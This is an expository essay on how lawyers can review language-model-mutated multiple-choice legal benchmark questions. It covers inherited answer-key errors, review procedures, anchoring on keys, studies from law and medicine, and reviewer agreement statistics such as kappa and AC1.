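A second correct option is a bigger problem in some question formats than in others. In an ordinary question, a solver may still happen to choose the option marked correct in the answer key. Molfetta and colleagues also tested two formats in which a solver is less likely to succeed by chance.

In one, they replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct", which became the new key. This works for the original wage-claim question, because B, C and D are all wrong. It fails for the version with the new option D, because removing A leaves "fewer than 24 months passed", which is still correct. Solvers who choose that option are marked wrong, while those who wrongly reject it and choose the new key are marked right. The new key also contradicts itself if read literally, because it is one of the provided options. "None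 of the other choices", the phrase Zhao and colleagues used, avoids this.

In the other format, the model had to name "the three incorrect option letters". With the new option D, only B and C are incorrect, so no accurate response can list three letters. The answer in the marking scheme is B, C and D, which a solver could reach only by guessing that the question's author preferred A.

Molfetta and colleagues tried both formats on MMLU's Professional Law questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.1 percent on the standard questions, 73.8 percent when it had to select the incorrect options, and 37.6 percent when "none" was the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 66.9, 65.7 and 38.1 percent. Molfetta and colleagues see the low "none" scores as evidence that models exploit patterns in the options instead of reasoning about the law. But a distractor that was actually correct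 would also lower these scores, so the interpretation depends partly on the quality of the original questions.

### Errors that a faithful mutation inherits

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) examined that quality by reviewing 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, a set of 5,700 questions named MMLU-Redux. The reviewers first checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. They looked for each question's original source where they could, but used their own judgment even when the source gave an answer. The results for Professional Law were as follows.

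| Finding | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No error | 82 |
| Unclear question, including missing information | 4 |
| Unclear options | 1 |
| No correct answer | 0 |
| More than one correct answer | 11 |
| Wrong key | 2 |

The error rate in Professional Law was 18 percent, compared with an estimated 6.49 percent for MMLU as a whole. Professional Law also had more questions with multiple correct answers than any other subject. Because the sample was only 100 questions, the true rate across all 1,534 could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 27 percent. The paper's authors reviewed the questions themselves and measured agreement between reviewers in five subjects, none of them law. They also note that the law questions assume US law without saying so, which a stricter reviewer might count as another defect.

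Replacing the keyed option with "none" still leaves a correct option if the question had two correct answers or its key was wrong from the start. Thirteen of the 100 sampled questions had one of these defects, so the defects could account for roughly 13 points of the 44.5- and 28.8-point falls that Molfetta and colleagues found. They can't be the main cause, because the two models' scores also fell by 30.5 and 34.3 points on MMLU's jurisprudence questions, which had neither defect in the sample. The models seem to be bad at recognising that no option is right, but the Professional Law figures probably exaggerate the weakness.

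Gema and colleagues also found that models did about as well or better on the faulty Professional Law questions than on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answer keys, since a model should not otherwise match a wrong key. This argument is weaker for law than for other subjects because most of the faulty law questions have a correct key but also another correct option, so a model can match the key by reasoning well.

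A faithful mutation preserves all of these errors, just as it preserves a missing premise. If the benchmark's key was wrong for the original, it is wrong for the variant too, and if two options were correct, both usually remain so. If each of the 100 sampled law questions had five faithful variants, the 18 faulty originals would produce 90 faulty variants. If the mutations also spoiled one in ten variants of the sound questions, the share of sound variants would fall from 82 percent to 73.8 percent (0.82 × 0.9). A reviewer who checks only that each variant matches its original will find the errors introduced by mutation but miss those inherited from the original.

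Some legal benchmarks have needed far more correction than this. In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 500 questions from LawBench, a widely used benchmark of Chinese legal tasks. The questions came from people seeking legal advice online, and the benchmark supplied a model answer to each. A language model flagged possible errors and drafted revisions, which legal professionals reviewed line by line. They found and corrected legal or factual errors in 340 of the 500 answers (68 percent).

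A property service contract binds every owner in a building if the owners' committee has lawfully signed it, but one answer wrongly stated that all the owners must sign. If someone turned this answer into a multiple-choice question, the false rule would become the key and the true one might appear as a distractor. Anyone who chose the true rule would then be marked wrong in every faithful rewording of the question.

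Another question asked whether a parent's drunk driving in 2011 would affect a child's application to an aviation school. Drunk driving became a crime in China on 1 May 2011, but the original answer did not distinguish between incidents before and after that date. A mutation that moved the incident from April to June would change the legal position, yet the faulty answer would seem to fit both versions.

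The 68 percent rate does not carry over to multiple-choice questions because it describes open-ended answers, some of which were corrected for missing citations or for failing to address what the person had asked. The reviewers were members of the research team, supervised by a member with a bachelor's degree in law, and the team then used the corrected answers to evaluate its own system. Lu and colleagues relied on a language model to find the errors, so some that it missed may remain.

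A published answer key may contain errors, so a lawyer should solve the original question and test each of its options before anyone rewrites it. Correcting an error at that stage keeps it out of every faithful variant, so no one has to trace it through all of them later.

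## How lawyers carry out the review

The order of the checks matters because a reviewer who has seen the answer key can no longer read the question as a solver would. The procedure below combines steps from several studies in law and medicine, and no published study seems to use all of it.

1. The reviewer receives the mutated question without the original or the key, answers it, and writes down the reason and anything the question left to assumption.
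2. The reviewer then sees the original, the key and the note on what the mutation should preserve, and judges whether the variant still tests the same issue and reasoning step.
3. As a separate judgment, the reviewer decides whether the key is right and every distractor wrong.
4. The reviewer labels any defect and cites the statute, judgment or stated fact that proves it.
5. A second reviewer does all of this without seeing the first one's work.
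6. If the two disagree, a more senior lawyer decides.
7. The team keeps, repairs or drops the question. A repaired question goes back to step 1.

In step 1, the solving review, the expert answers the question without seeing the answer key. In steps 2 and 3, the comparison review, the expert sees both versions and the key and judges whether they match.

Suppose a language model moves the filing date in the wage-claim question to 10 April 2025 but leaves the answer key at A. The first reviewer's record might look like this.

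| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Unaided answer | B |
| Assumptions | None |
| Same issue and reasoning step? | Yes, the solver still counts from the due date to the filing date |
| Is the key right? | No, it says A |
| Other options | C and D are wrong |
| Defect | Changed answer |
| Authority | The two-year rule in the question, which makes the deadline 1 March 2025 |
| Proposal | Change the key to B |

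Another lawyer can check each line of this record in a minute or two, but would have to start the review again if given only a verdict of "invalid".

### Judging intent and answer separately

A variant can pass step 2 and fail step 3, or the reverse. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), two clinicians rated 197 altered medical questions on whether the correct answer had shifted and, separately, on whether the question was valid. The stricter clinician found no shifted answers but called 26.9 percent of the questions invalid. If the clinicians had rated only the answers, those questions would have counted as unchanged or, at worst, ambiguous. The other clinician called only 5.6 percent invalid, so the validity judgment also seems to depend heavily on who makes it.

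In *EXCISE* (2026), which adds distracting sentences to medical questions, reviewers also judged separately whether the added sentence changed the correct option and whether a clinician would use it as evidence. A lawyer could make the same two judgments about an added fact, such as a letter of complaint in the wage claim. If the answer stays the same but a lawyer would want to rely on the letter, the variant probably raises a second issue.

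Labeling each defect helps the team decide how to handle it. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) used labels for a wrong answer, missing information and irrelevance to medicine. A team can correct a wrong answer and restore a missing fact from the original question. If a variant tests the wrong issue, discarding it and generating another is usually easier.

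Reviewers also need written rules on what counts as a failure. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests models on French text with small surface edits. It fails a variant if the edit removes a negation or changes a number, or if the source question was already defective, for example because several options are clearly correct. The researchers still had to clarify their guidelines on when a misspelling is recoverable and when it affects the task. Lawyers would face the same difficulty with a misspelled negation such as "do nt apply".

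### Second opinions and repairs

Wang and colleagues followed steps 5 and 6 closely when checking their pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Eight master's students in criminal law reviewed 12,564 pairs in four batches, with two students independently reviewing each batch. They checked whether both versions described the same case, whether the new facts were enough to defeat the charge, and whether the order of events still made sense. Each student then voted to keep or discard the pair and gave a brief reason if they found it invalid.

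The students agreed on 11,072 pairs (88.1 percent), and the researchers adopted those decisions directly. The other 1,492 pairs went to a law professor with 13 years' experience in criminal law, who reread both versions and the students' reasons. In all, the review discarded 1,086 pairs and kept 11,478, or 91.4 percent.

The students did not discuss their disagreements first, so a confident reviewer could not sway the other. But the professor did not recheck the pairs on which the students agreed, and both students knew which outcome each version was supposed to have. If the same plausible but inadequate defence misled them both, the pair stayed in the dataset. The professor could guard against this by also reading a random sample of the pairs they agreed on.

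Wang and colleagues' reviewers could only retain or discard questions. Repairing flawed questions saves more of them, but a repair is also a mutation and can introduce a new defect. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a check on repaired medical questions, some of which had options that gave away the answer. Medical experts reviewed 150 sampled repairs to the options and judged whether each question was still valid and still had one best answer. In the wage-claim record above, changing the key to B is a safe repair, but if option C were also rewritten, all four options would need to be checked again.

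### What each kind of review catches

Solving and comparison reviews have different blind spots.

| Defect | Solving review | Comparison review |
|---|---|---|
| The variant drops a needed fact | Finds it if the solver notices the assumption | Finds it if the reviewer checks the original's facts one by one |
| The variant needs a rule that the original did not | Likely to find it | Likely to miss it, because nothing is missing from the text |
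| The answer changed but the key did not | Finds it as a clash with the key | Finds it if the reviewer works out the answer again |
| A distractor is also correct | Finds it if the solver tests every option | Often misses it, because the key looks right |
| The variant tests a different issue | Misses it, because the solver has no original | Likely to find it |
| The original was already wrong | Likely to find it | Likely to miss it, because the two versions match |

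Another weakness of the comparison review is that the key influences the reader. Suppose a variant moves the filing date to 28 February 2025 and the key says B, "Late, because more than two years passed". The wages were due on 1 March 2023, so the claim is in time by one day. A reviewer who reads the key first may see dates two years apart and accept it, and is less likely to count the days than one who has to answer first.

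Evidence of this influence comes from other kinds of expert work. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled passages of transcripts with and without suggestions from a language model. Their labels matched the model's 43.9 percent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 percent when they saw its suggestions. The study concludes that the suggestions anchored the experts, meaning that they adjusted from the model's answer instead of forming their own. Some of the increase may be improvement, since a suggestion can point out something an expert overlooked. Labelling passages also involves more judgment than checking a filing deadline. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers and leaves open whether people with expert knowledge would resist it better. Lawyers checking an answer key might resist it better, but it would be unwise to rely on that when the key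 is so easy to hide.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, separates two kinds of verdict in its review pack for clinicians. A clinician's verdict counts as "endorsement" if the item shows a rejection and the reasons for it, and as "measurement" if the item hides which AI judge said what and whether the note has been edited. By this standard, a lawyer who is shown an answer key and approves it has only endorsed it.

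Hiding the answer key is not always enough to keep a reviewer's answers independent. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, without seeing its answer key. However, they saw a long answer from GPT-4, which they also had to evaluate. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model's answers matched the key only 20 percent of the time. Both the model's answer and this warning could have affected the clinicians' own answers. The first reader of a mutated question should therefore receive it without the generating model's explanation.

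The same study shows why solving a question is not enough to show whether it is valid. When both clinicians disagreed with the key, the key could have been wrong, or the question could have been so hard that both missed it. They could also have disagreed because they had trained in the UK and the questions assumed US practice. To choose between these explanations, someone has to look at the key and find an authority for or against it, as in steps 3 and 4.

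### Exam questions rewritten for Portuguese law

The most detailed evidence on lawyers as solvers comes from *LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 341 exams with solutions from the law faculty of the University of Lisbon and had GPT-4o convert the mostly open-ended questions into multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions. After they removed duplicates and questions that cited specific articles by number, 4,723 questions in 31 fields of law remained. This is close to mutation because a model rewrote existing questions that had official answers, but it changed their format instead of producing variants in the same format.

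A practising lawyer who co-wrote the paper first reviewed 33 questions from two fields. Four (12 percent) had wrong answers, and five (15 percent) needed minor changes to their wording or legal terms. In a partly overlapping sample of 64 questions based on a case description, the lawyer found 12 that mainly tested whether the solver could interpret the text. Comparing answers with the key would not have revealed this failure of intent.

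Canaverde and colleagues then drew 1,000 questions from ten fields, divided them at random into groups of 50, and asked lawyers to answer them. The lawyers could consult statutes, books and the internet, but not other people or language models. Twenty-two lawyers gave 1,183 answers. Two lawyers answered each of 350 questions, so their answers can be compared. The table lists the fields from most to least agreement. Accuracy is the share of agreed answers that match the key.

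| Field | Questions | Agreement (%) | Accuracy when they agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour law | 38 | 71.1 | 93.1 |
| Commercial law | 35 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Administrative law | 40 | 68.3 | 80.2 |
| EU law | 34 | 65.2 | 88.5 |
| Constitutional law | 39 | 61.5 | 95.4 |
| Civil procedure | 34 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Family law | 33 | 57.4 | 87.0 |
| Criminal law | 40 | 56.9 | 86.0 |
| Public international law | 23 | 56.1 | 91.7 |
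| Contract law | 34 | 54.9 | 91.3 |
| All fields | 350 | 62.4 | 88.9 |

Higher agreement did not always come with higher accuracy. Agreement was lowest on the contract-law questions, yet the agreed answers usually matched the key. In administrative law, agreement was fairly high but accuracy was the lowest, which is consistent with several keys being wrong. However, that field had about 27 agreed answers, so two or three questions would account for most of the gap.

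Overall, 11.1 percent of the agreed answers contradicted the key. Canaverde and colleagues note that this is close to the 12 percent of wrong answers in the lawyer's sample, and they suggest that it may be a better estimate of the true rate. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because two lawyers can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose each lawyer is right with probability p, the question has m options, and wrong answers fall evenly and independently on the others. Even if every key is correct, the share of agreed answers that are wrong is

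((1 − p)² / (m − 1)) / (p² + (1 − p)² / (m − 1)).

The lawyers in the paired groups scored about 74 percent on average. With p = 0.74, the formula gives 4 percent for questions with four options and 11 percent for true/false questions. The lawyers' mistakes could therefore explain a good part of the 11.1 percent, and more if the same tempting wrong option misled both lawyers. On the other hand, the 11.1 percent leaves out wrong keys on questions where the lawyers disagreed. It is useful for picking out questions to check more closely, but it is a poor estimate of how many keys are wrong.

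The researchers also went back to two lawyers who had answered 100 questions between them and disagreed with the key on 32. They showed the lawyers the official solutions and received comments on 13 of the 32. In six cases, the question was ambiguous and both answers were defensible. In the other seven, the lawyer had been inattentive, which the lawyers blamed partly on answering so many questions in a row. If the same proportion holds for all 32, about 15 of the 100 questions were ambiguous (32 × 6/13 ≈ 14.8). The true figure could be higher, because this estimate assumes that none of the correctly answered questions was ambiguous.

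Oddly, none of the 13 comments identified a wrong key. If 12 of the 100 keys had been wrong, a lawyer who answered those questions correctly would have appeared to be wrong each time, so several of the 13 should have been such cases. The 13 may not be typical of the 32. The lawyers could also see the official solution and may have accepted it too easily.

Canaverde and colleagues suggest that future studies show participants the solution as they respond to each question and ask them to comment on any discrepancy. This nearly matches the order of steps 1 to 3, and the lawyers would not have to reconstruct their reasoning later. They also suggest control questions to detect lapses of attention. Shorter sessions would probably also help.

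### Lawyers outside their specialty

One objection to having lawyers solve the questions is that lawyers specialise. Each group of LegalBench.PT questions mixed fields, so a lawyer who handles labour disputes might have had to answer questions on criminal law or international treaties. The scores seem to support the objection. Individual lawyers scored between 56.1 and 91.4 percent, and most scored closer to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, than to GPT-4o. In one group, two lawyers scored 59.1 and 67.1 percent on questions where all four models in the comparison scored above 80 percent.

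The study does not break down its results by each lawyer's field, so it cannot show how much of this was due to specialisation. The two lawyers who gave feedback mentioned inattention and ambiguity, not unfamiliar law. They could also look up the law, although someone answering 50 questions for a survey may not look up much.

The objection is strongest when a team treats a solver's answer as final. If a tax lawyer gets a family-law question wrong, that is weak evidence of a flaw in the question. In the procedure above, a mismatch between the solver's answer and the key only starts an inquiry, in which the solver has to find legal authority for one of the two answers. A non-specialist's false alarms mainly waste time. A more serious problem is that a non-specialist may make the same error as the generating model and approve a wrong key.

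The specialist knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the question. Any careful lawyer can solve the wage-claim question because its text includes the rule. If solvers are supposed to know the rule already, the reviewer needs to practise in that field and jurisdiction. However, specialists may supply a missing rule without noticing that the question omits it. Pairing a specialist with a lawyer from another field could catch more defects than using two specialists, but no study seems to have tested this on legal questions.

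### Why reviewers rejected more than half of a German set

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to write questions about German statutes that had changed. Each question contains a date, and the correct answer depends on which version of the statute applied then. In one, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease in February 2025. The objection is valid in form because the Civil Code has required only "text form" since 1 January 2025. Before then, it had to be in writing, so an email would not have been enough.

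Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer evaluated 697 of these questions with their answers and accepted 312, or 44.8 percent. They had four main reasons for rejecting the others.

| Reason for rejection | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The amendment was only editorial | The question had no change in the law to test |
| The question combined several independent questions | It had no single legal issue |
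| The result was the same under both versions | The date did not affect the answer |
| The answer contained legal errors | The key was wrong |

The third reason concerns the same failure as a mutation that leaves the answer unchanged. If the tenant had sent a signed letter, the objection would have been valid in form under both versions. The question would still have had a correct answer, but it would not have tested whether a model knew about the amendment. A reviewer who only solved it would have found nothing wrong. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to know what the question should test and solve it under both versions.

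These questions are open-ended rather than multiple choice, and the model wrote most of them directly from the statutes. The 84 accepted questions that involve several provisions are closer to mutations, because the model first wrote a question under current law, then rewrote it with an earlier date so that at least one older provision applied. Prior and colleagues do not report how many questions were rejected for each reason, so it is impossible to say whether wrong answers or pointless amendments caused more rejections.

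The acceptance rate is much lower than the 91.4 percent in Wang and colleagues' review, but an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was filtered out before the review. In Wang and colleagues' study, automated checks and failed attempts had reduced 20,055 candidate cases to 12,564 pairs before the students saw any, so only 57.2 percent of the original candidates survived. Prior and colleagues also used a model to confirm that each amendment was substantive before it wrote a question, yet the reviewers still found editorial amendments.

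### When the lawyer approves only the categories

Some benchmarks consult a legal expert who does not read the items. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert flaws into more than 7,500 contracts. The flaws fall into ten categories, such as omissions and inconsistent terms, and either contradict another part of the contract or conflict with the law. One legal expert confirmed that the categories were relevant to real contracts. Three experts in natural language processing then judged whether individual changes were meaningful legal contradictions.

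The three reviewers, who had no legal training, approved 98.58 percent of the changes and agreed with one another almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the changes meant to create contradictions within a contract do so, because a careful reader can see without legal training that a clause allowing 30 days for payment conflicts with one allowing 60. It is weaker evidence for conflicts with the law, which make up 11,507 of the 23,955 changes, because three people without legal training may all accept a wrong explanation of a statute from the model. The sample size is also unclear, since the paper describes 13,275 changes as 25 percent of the dataset, but they would be about 55 percent of its stated total.

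Having a lawyer read a small sample of the items can add a direct check that this design lacks. For *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about court decisions, annotators accepted 574 of 638 claims, and 500 of those became the test set. An attorney then reviewed 50 of the claims and found no problems with their accuracy or quality, though a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest error rate.

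### The physicians' audit of mutated questions

The closest study of mutated multiple-choice questions comes from medicine. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) changed MedQA questions in six ways to see whether models that had answered the originals correctly would still succeed. In a blind review, two board-certified physicians judged 100 mutated questions for each of three types of change.

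| Mutation | What it does | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which medication is not the best, so that the other options become correct | 96% |
| Physiological impossibility | Replaces a number with an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and adds a correct option saying that the text contains false information | 97% |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options until there are eight or nine | 86% |

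Adding distractors caused the most trouble, probably because each new option might accidentally be true. If a question gains four options, each fails independently, and these failures explain all the invalid questions, then a defect rate of only about 3.7 percent per option is enough to lower the validity rate to 86 percent (0.963⁴ ≈ 0.86).

The same change could be riskier in law, because a model could easily add a second correct option, such as "Timely, because fewer than 24 months passed". Inversion would also be awkward, because someone would have to decide whether an option with the right conclusion but a bad reason counts as "not correct". A legal version of the impossible number might be a claim filed on 30 February, which is easier to check than the other two changes.

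Two other mutations can produce invalid questions, although Pan and colleagues treat them as "effectively 100% valid" because of the way they work. One replaces the correct option with a statement that no option is correct, which fails if the original question had a second correct option. The other adds irrelevant details to the story. The physicians also reviewed 300 mutated prompts from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations, and found that 97 of the 100 with added irrelevant details were valid. The rate was also 97 percent for impossible numbers, and 92 percent for misleading cues, such as a remark that colleagues favour the wrong answer.

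The audit gives one validity rate for each mutation, so it does not show how many of the 14 failures among the expanded questions came from a second correct answer. That breakdown would be more useful to a benchmark maker than the rate. The physicians judged only a sample of the mutated questions, and the rest went to the models without an expert reading them.

### The nearest legal multiple-choice study

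Law still seems to have no equivalent of the physicians' audit, and *LexFlip* acknowledges that a small expert study would be stronger evidence than its own labels.

Hu and Liu's work is the closest in format. They turned 19,129 descriptions of Chinese criminal cases into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct crime and three similar ones. Ten law graduate students identified the crimes that lawyers easily confuse, and legal experts prepared the synonyms and the elements of each crime for use in the mutations. This was meant to keep the legal facts and logic the same after each change.

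This vetting covers the material used to build the mutated questions, but not the finished questions. In one type of mutation, Hu and Liu add elements of a similar crime to the end of the case facts. In one of their examples, a factory worker causes a fire by breaking safety rules. The correct answer is negligently causing a serious accident, and arson is a similar crime. If the added text says that the worker meant to start the fire, it may contradict the earlier facts or make arson the correct answer. An expert who approved the list of elements for arson would have had no reason to object, because the problem arises only when that element is added to this case.

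## How reliable the reviewers are and what reliability costs

When two lawyers review the same questions, benchmark makers usually report how often they agree. That figure can be low even though the reviewers did well, or very high even though they barely read the questions. A team has to test the reviewers themselves to find out how many defects they miss, and this takes more paid time.

### Agreement beyond chance

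Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Some agreement would occur even if neither read the questions. Two reviewers who each accept 80 percent of items at random will both accept 64 percent and both reject 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

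where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of items that each reviewer accepts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two lawyers review 200 mutated questions. Both accept 150, both reject 30, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts. They agree on 90 percent, and each accepts 80 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

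Now suppose the questions are better. Both lawyers accept 198, and each rejects a different one of the remaining two. Raw agreement is 99 percent. But each lawyer accepts 99.5 percent, so the expected agreement is 0.995² + 0.005² = 0.99005, and

κ = (0.99 − 0.99005) / (1 − 0.99005) ≈ −0.005.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The result makes some sense, because the two lawyers never rejected the same question and so gave no evidence that they can recognise the same defect. However, it depends on very few questions. If one lawyer had rejected both doubtful questions and the other had rejected only one of them, kappa would have been 0.66.

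### Gwet's AC1 and its critics

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, that has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible verdicts, the estimate is

pₑ = 2a(1 − a),

where a is the average share of items that the reviewers accept. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this term can never exceed 0.5. It also shrinks as the verdicts become more one-sided, whereas kappa's chance term grows. In the case with 198 joint acceptances, it is only 0.00995, and AC1 is about 0.99.

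| Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 198 | 2 | 0 | 99% | −0.005 | 0.99 |
| 198 | 1 | 1 | 99.5% | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Statisticians still disagree about whether kappa or AC1 is the better measure. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises both sides. In simulations, Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample, and they recommend it for small samples in which most verdicts are the same. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because it rests on a different model of chance and so measures something different.

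A calculation supports the critics. If two reviewers each accept a random 99 percent of items without reading them, they will agree on about 98 percent. Their expected kappa is 0, but their AC1 is about 0.98. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that reviewers can tell a sound question from a defective one.

Against Gwet, Kraemer and colleagues argue that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are all very similar (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, 2023). On this view, kappa is low because the sample has too few defects to test the reviewers, and the remedy is a more varied sample.

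The labels often attached to kappa values also need care. Landis and Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, these labels are inappropriate for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's.

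### The paradox in two legal reviews

The paradox arises in *IndicIPR-QA* (Islam and Abulaish, 2026), which presents 4,462 question-answer pairs on India's seven intellectual property statutes. GPT-4o wrote the questions and copied each answer from the statute. Two law graduates then independently rated 200 pairs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on three criteria. A pair counted as jointly acceptable if both graduates gave it at least 2.

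| Criterion | Jointly acceptable | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question is clear | 99.0% | 0.051 |
| The answer is correct | 95.0% | 0.328 |
| The answer is no longer than necessary | 75.5% | 0.613 |

Weighted kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 3. Without weights, kappa for clarity was −0.008. The criterion with the most rejections had the highest kappa because there were more rejections for the graduates to agree on. Both rejected 36 answers as too long, and only one of them rejected another 13. If the scores are reduced to accept or reject, the graduates agreed on 93.5 percent of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.81. They agreed more often on the questions' clarity, but kappa there was near zero.

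Islam and Abulaish ran the audit after building the dataset and did not change it in response, so the 36 answers that both graduates found too long are still there. The software that displayed the pairs also cut off long passages of statute, so the graduates may not always have seen a condition or exception that affected the answer. Their agreement that an answer is correct is weaker evidence when both were missing the same text.

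Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, met the same problem when two experts with doctorates in tax law checked a language model's summaries of Italian tax judgments. The experts independently scored 28 legal issues from 20 judgments on scales from 1 to 5. Their scores for the form of the summaries were identical 78.6 percent of the time and never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11. Their scores for whether each issue was stated at the right level of generality were identical less often, 64.3 percent of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.48. Both experts scored the outcome of every issue 5, which leaves kappa undefined.

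Piccioli and colleagues expected this and chose AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales, as their main measure. It was at least 0.93 on every scale, which fits the experts' similar scores. But nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so the result is little evidence of whether the experts would have spotted a bad summary.

A more demanding task in the same study is closer to judging a question's intent. Each expert listed the legal issues that a judgment decided, before looking at the model's list. Although they had already written guidelines together and tested them on 20 other judgments, one expert found 47 issues and the other found 37 of those and no others. Two lawyers comparing a mutated question with its original could likewise disagree about whether the mutated question raises one issue or two, even if they agree on the answer.

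For accept-or-reject reviews, the most useful things to report are the four counts behind these statistics: how many items both reviewers accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each rejected alone. Readers can then calculate any measure they prefer, including how far the reviewers agree on defects. If both reviewers reject b items and only one rejects d items, their agreement on rejections is 2b / (2b + d). This is 72 / 85, or 85 percent, for the overlong Indian answers and zero for the example with 198 joint acceptances.

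### When agreement is misleading

Lawyers can agree with each other because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to evaluate legal work that a language model had produced at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two versions, their choices matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time and the intended order of quality 66.9 percent of the time. The better versions also tended to be longer, so the researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which version was longer. Under their assumptions, length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version.

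Yang and colleagues caution that length may be part of quality in legal work, since careful analysis takes space. But the result shows how reviewers could agree because of a surface feature. Reviewers of multiple-choice questions might trust a long, precise-looking option or a fluent explanation, and two reviewers who both do so can agree on a wrong answer key.

Competent lawyers can also disagree because the law is unsettled. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from two-to-one decisions of US federal appeals courts. Each question gives the facts and the strongest arguments for each side, then asks which side should win. The official answer is the side that won in court, but one of the three judges rejected it after reading the full record. About 13,000 such decisions since 1950 met the dataset's criteria.

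A legal expert also reviewed pairs of contradictory answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers weighed the arguments differently. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, which is a matter of judgment. If a mutation produced such a question, a third lawyer's casting vote would decide the answer key, but the legal question would still be open. The team should discard the question unless it can name a controlling authority or rewrite the facts so that one side clearly wins.

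Some disagreement is also normal when lawyers judge the quality of reasoning. In Han, Zhao and colleagues' *LegalScope* (2026), two practising lawyers independently scored 280 model answers about Chinese cases. Their weighted kappa was 0.68 for the relevance of the cited law and 0.56 for the validity of the argument. The answers were open-ended, so these figures are more relevant to looser judgments, such as whether a distractor is plausible or a mutation tests the same reasoning step. They don't show how often lawyers would disagree about an answer key.

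### Planting defects to measure the miss rate

To measure directly what reviewers overlook, the team gives them questions with known defects. It takes questions that several lawyers have checked thoroughly, introduces one defect into each, and mixes them unmarked into the normal review. For the wage-claim question, one planted version could give the due date only as "early 2023", another could move the filing date to 10 April 2025 but leave the key at A, and a third could add "fewer than 24 months passed" as a distractor. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of planted defects they fail to catch.

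The team should calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of defect, because a lawyer who always notices a wrong answer key may still overlook a second correct option. It should also include thoroughly checked questions with no defect, to measure how often the reviewer rejects them.

The miss rate makes it possible to estimate how many defects remain after a review. Suppose a share q of the questions is defective, each reviewer misses a share m of the defects, and r reviewers work independently. If the team drops every question that anyone rejects, and nobody rejects a sound one, the defective share of the kept questions is

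q·mʳ / (1 − q + q·mʳ).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are defective and a reviewer catches 70 percent of them. One reviewer leaves 30 defective questions among the 930 kept, or 3.2 percent. A second reviewer would catch 70 percent of those 30, leaving 9 among 909, or 1.0 percent.

The second figure depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. Suppose 20 of the 100 defects are too subtle for either reviewer to see, and each reviewer catches 87.5 percent of the other 80. Each still catches 70 defects overall, but together they miss about 21, and 2.3 percent of the kept questions are defective. The team can detect this problem by planting defects and checking whether both reviewers miss the same ones.

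Rejecting a question whenever either reviewer objects also discards some sound questions. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound questions, two independent reviewers will together reject 9.75 percent, or about 88 of the 900 sound questions in this example. A senior lawyer who settles disagreements can restore many of these, but may also overrule a correct objection.

Without planted defects, the overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate roughly how many defects both missed. If each finds 14 defects and 10 of them are the same, the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 14 × 14 / 10 ≈ 20. The reviewers found 18 distinct defects between them, so about two remain. This estimate also assumes that the reviewers find defects independently, and it will be too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

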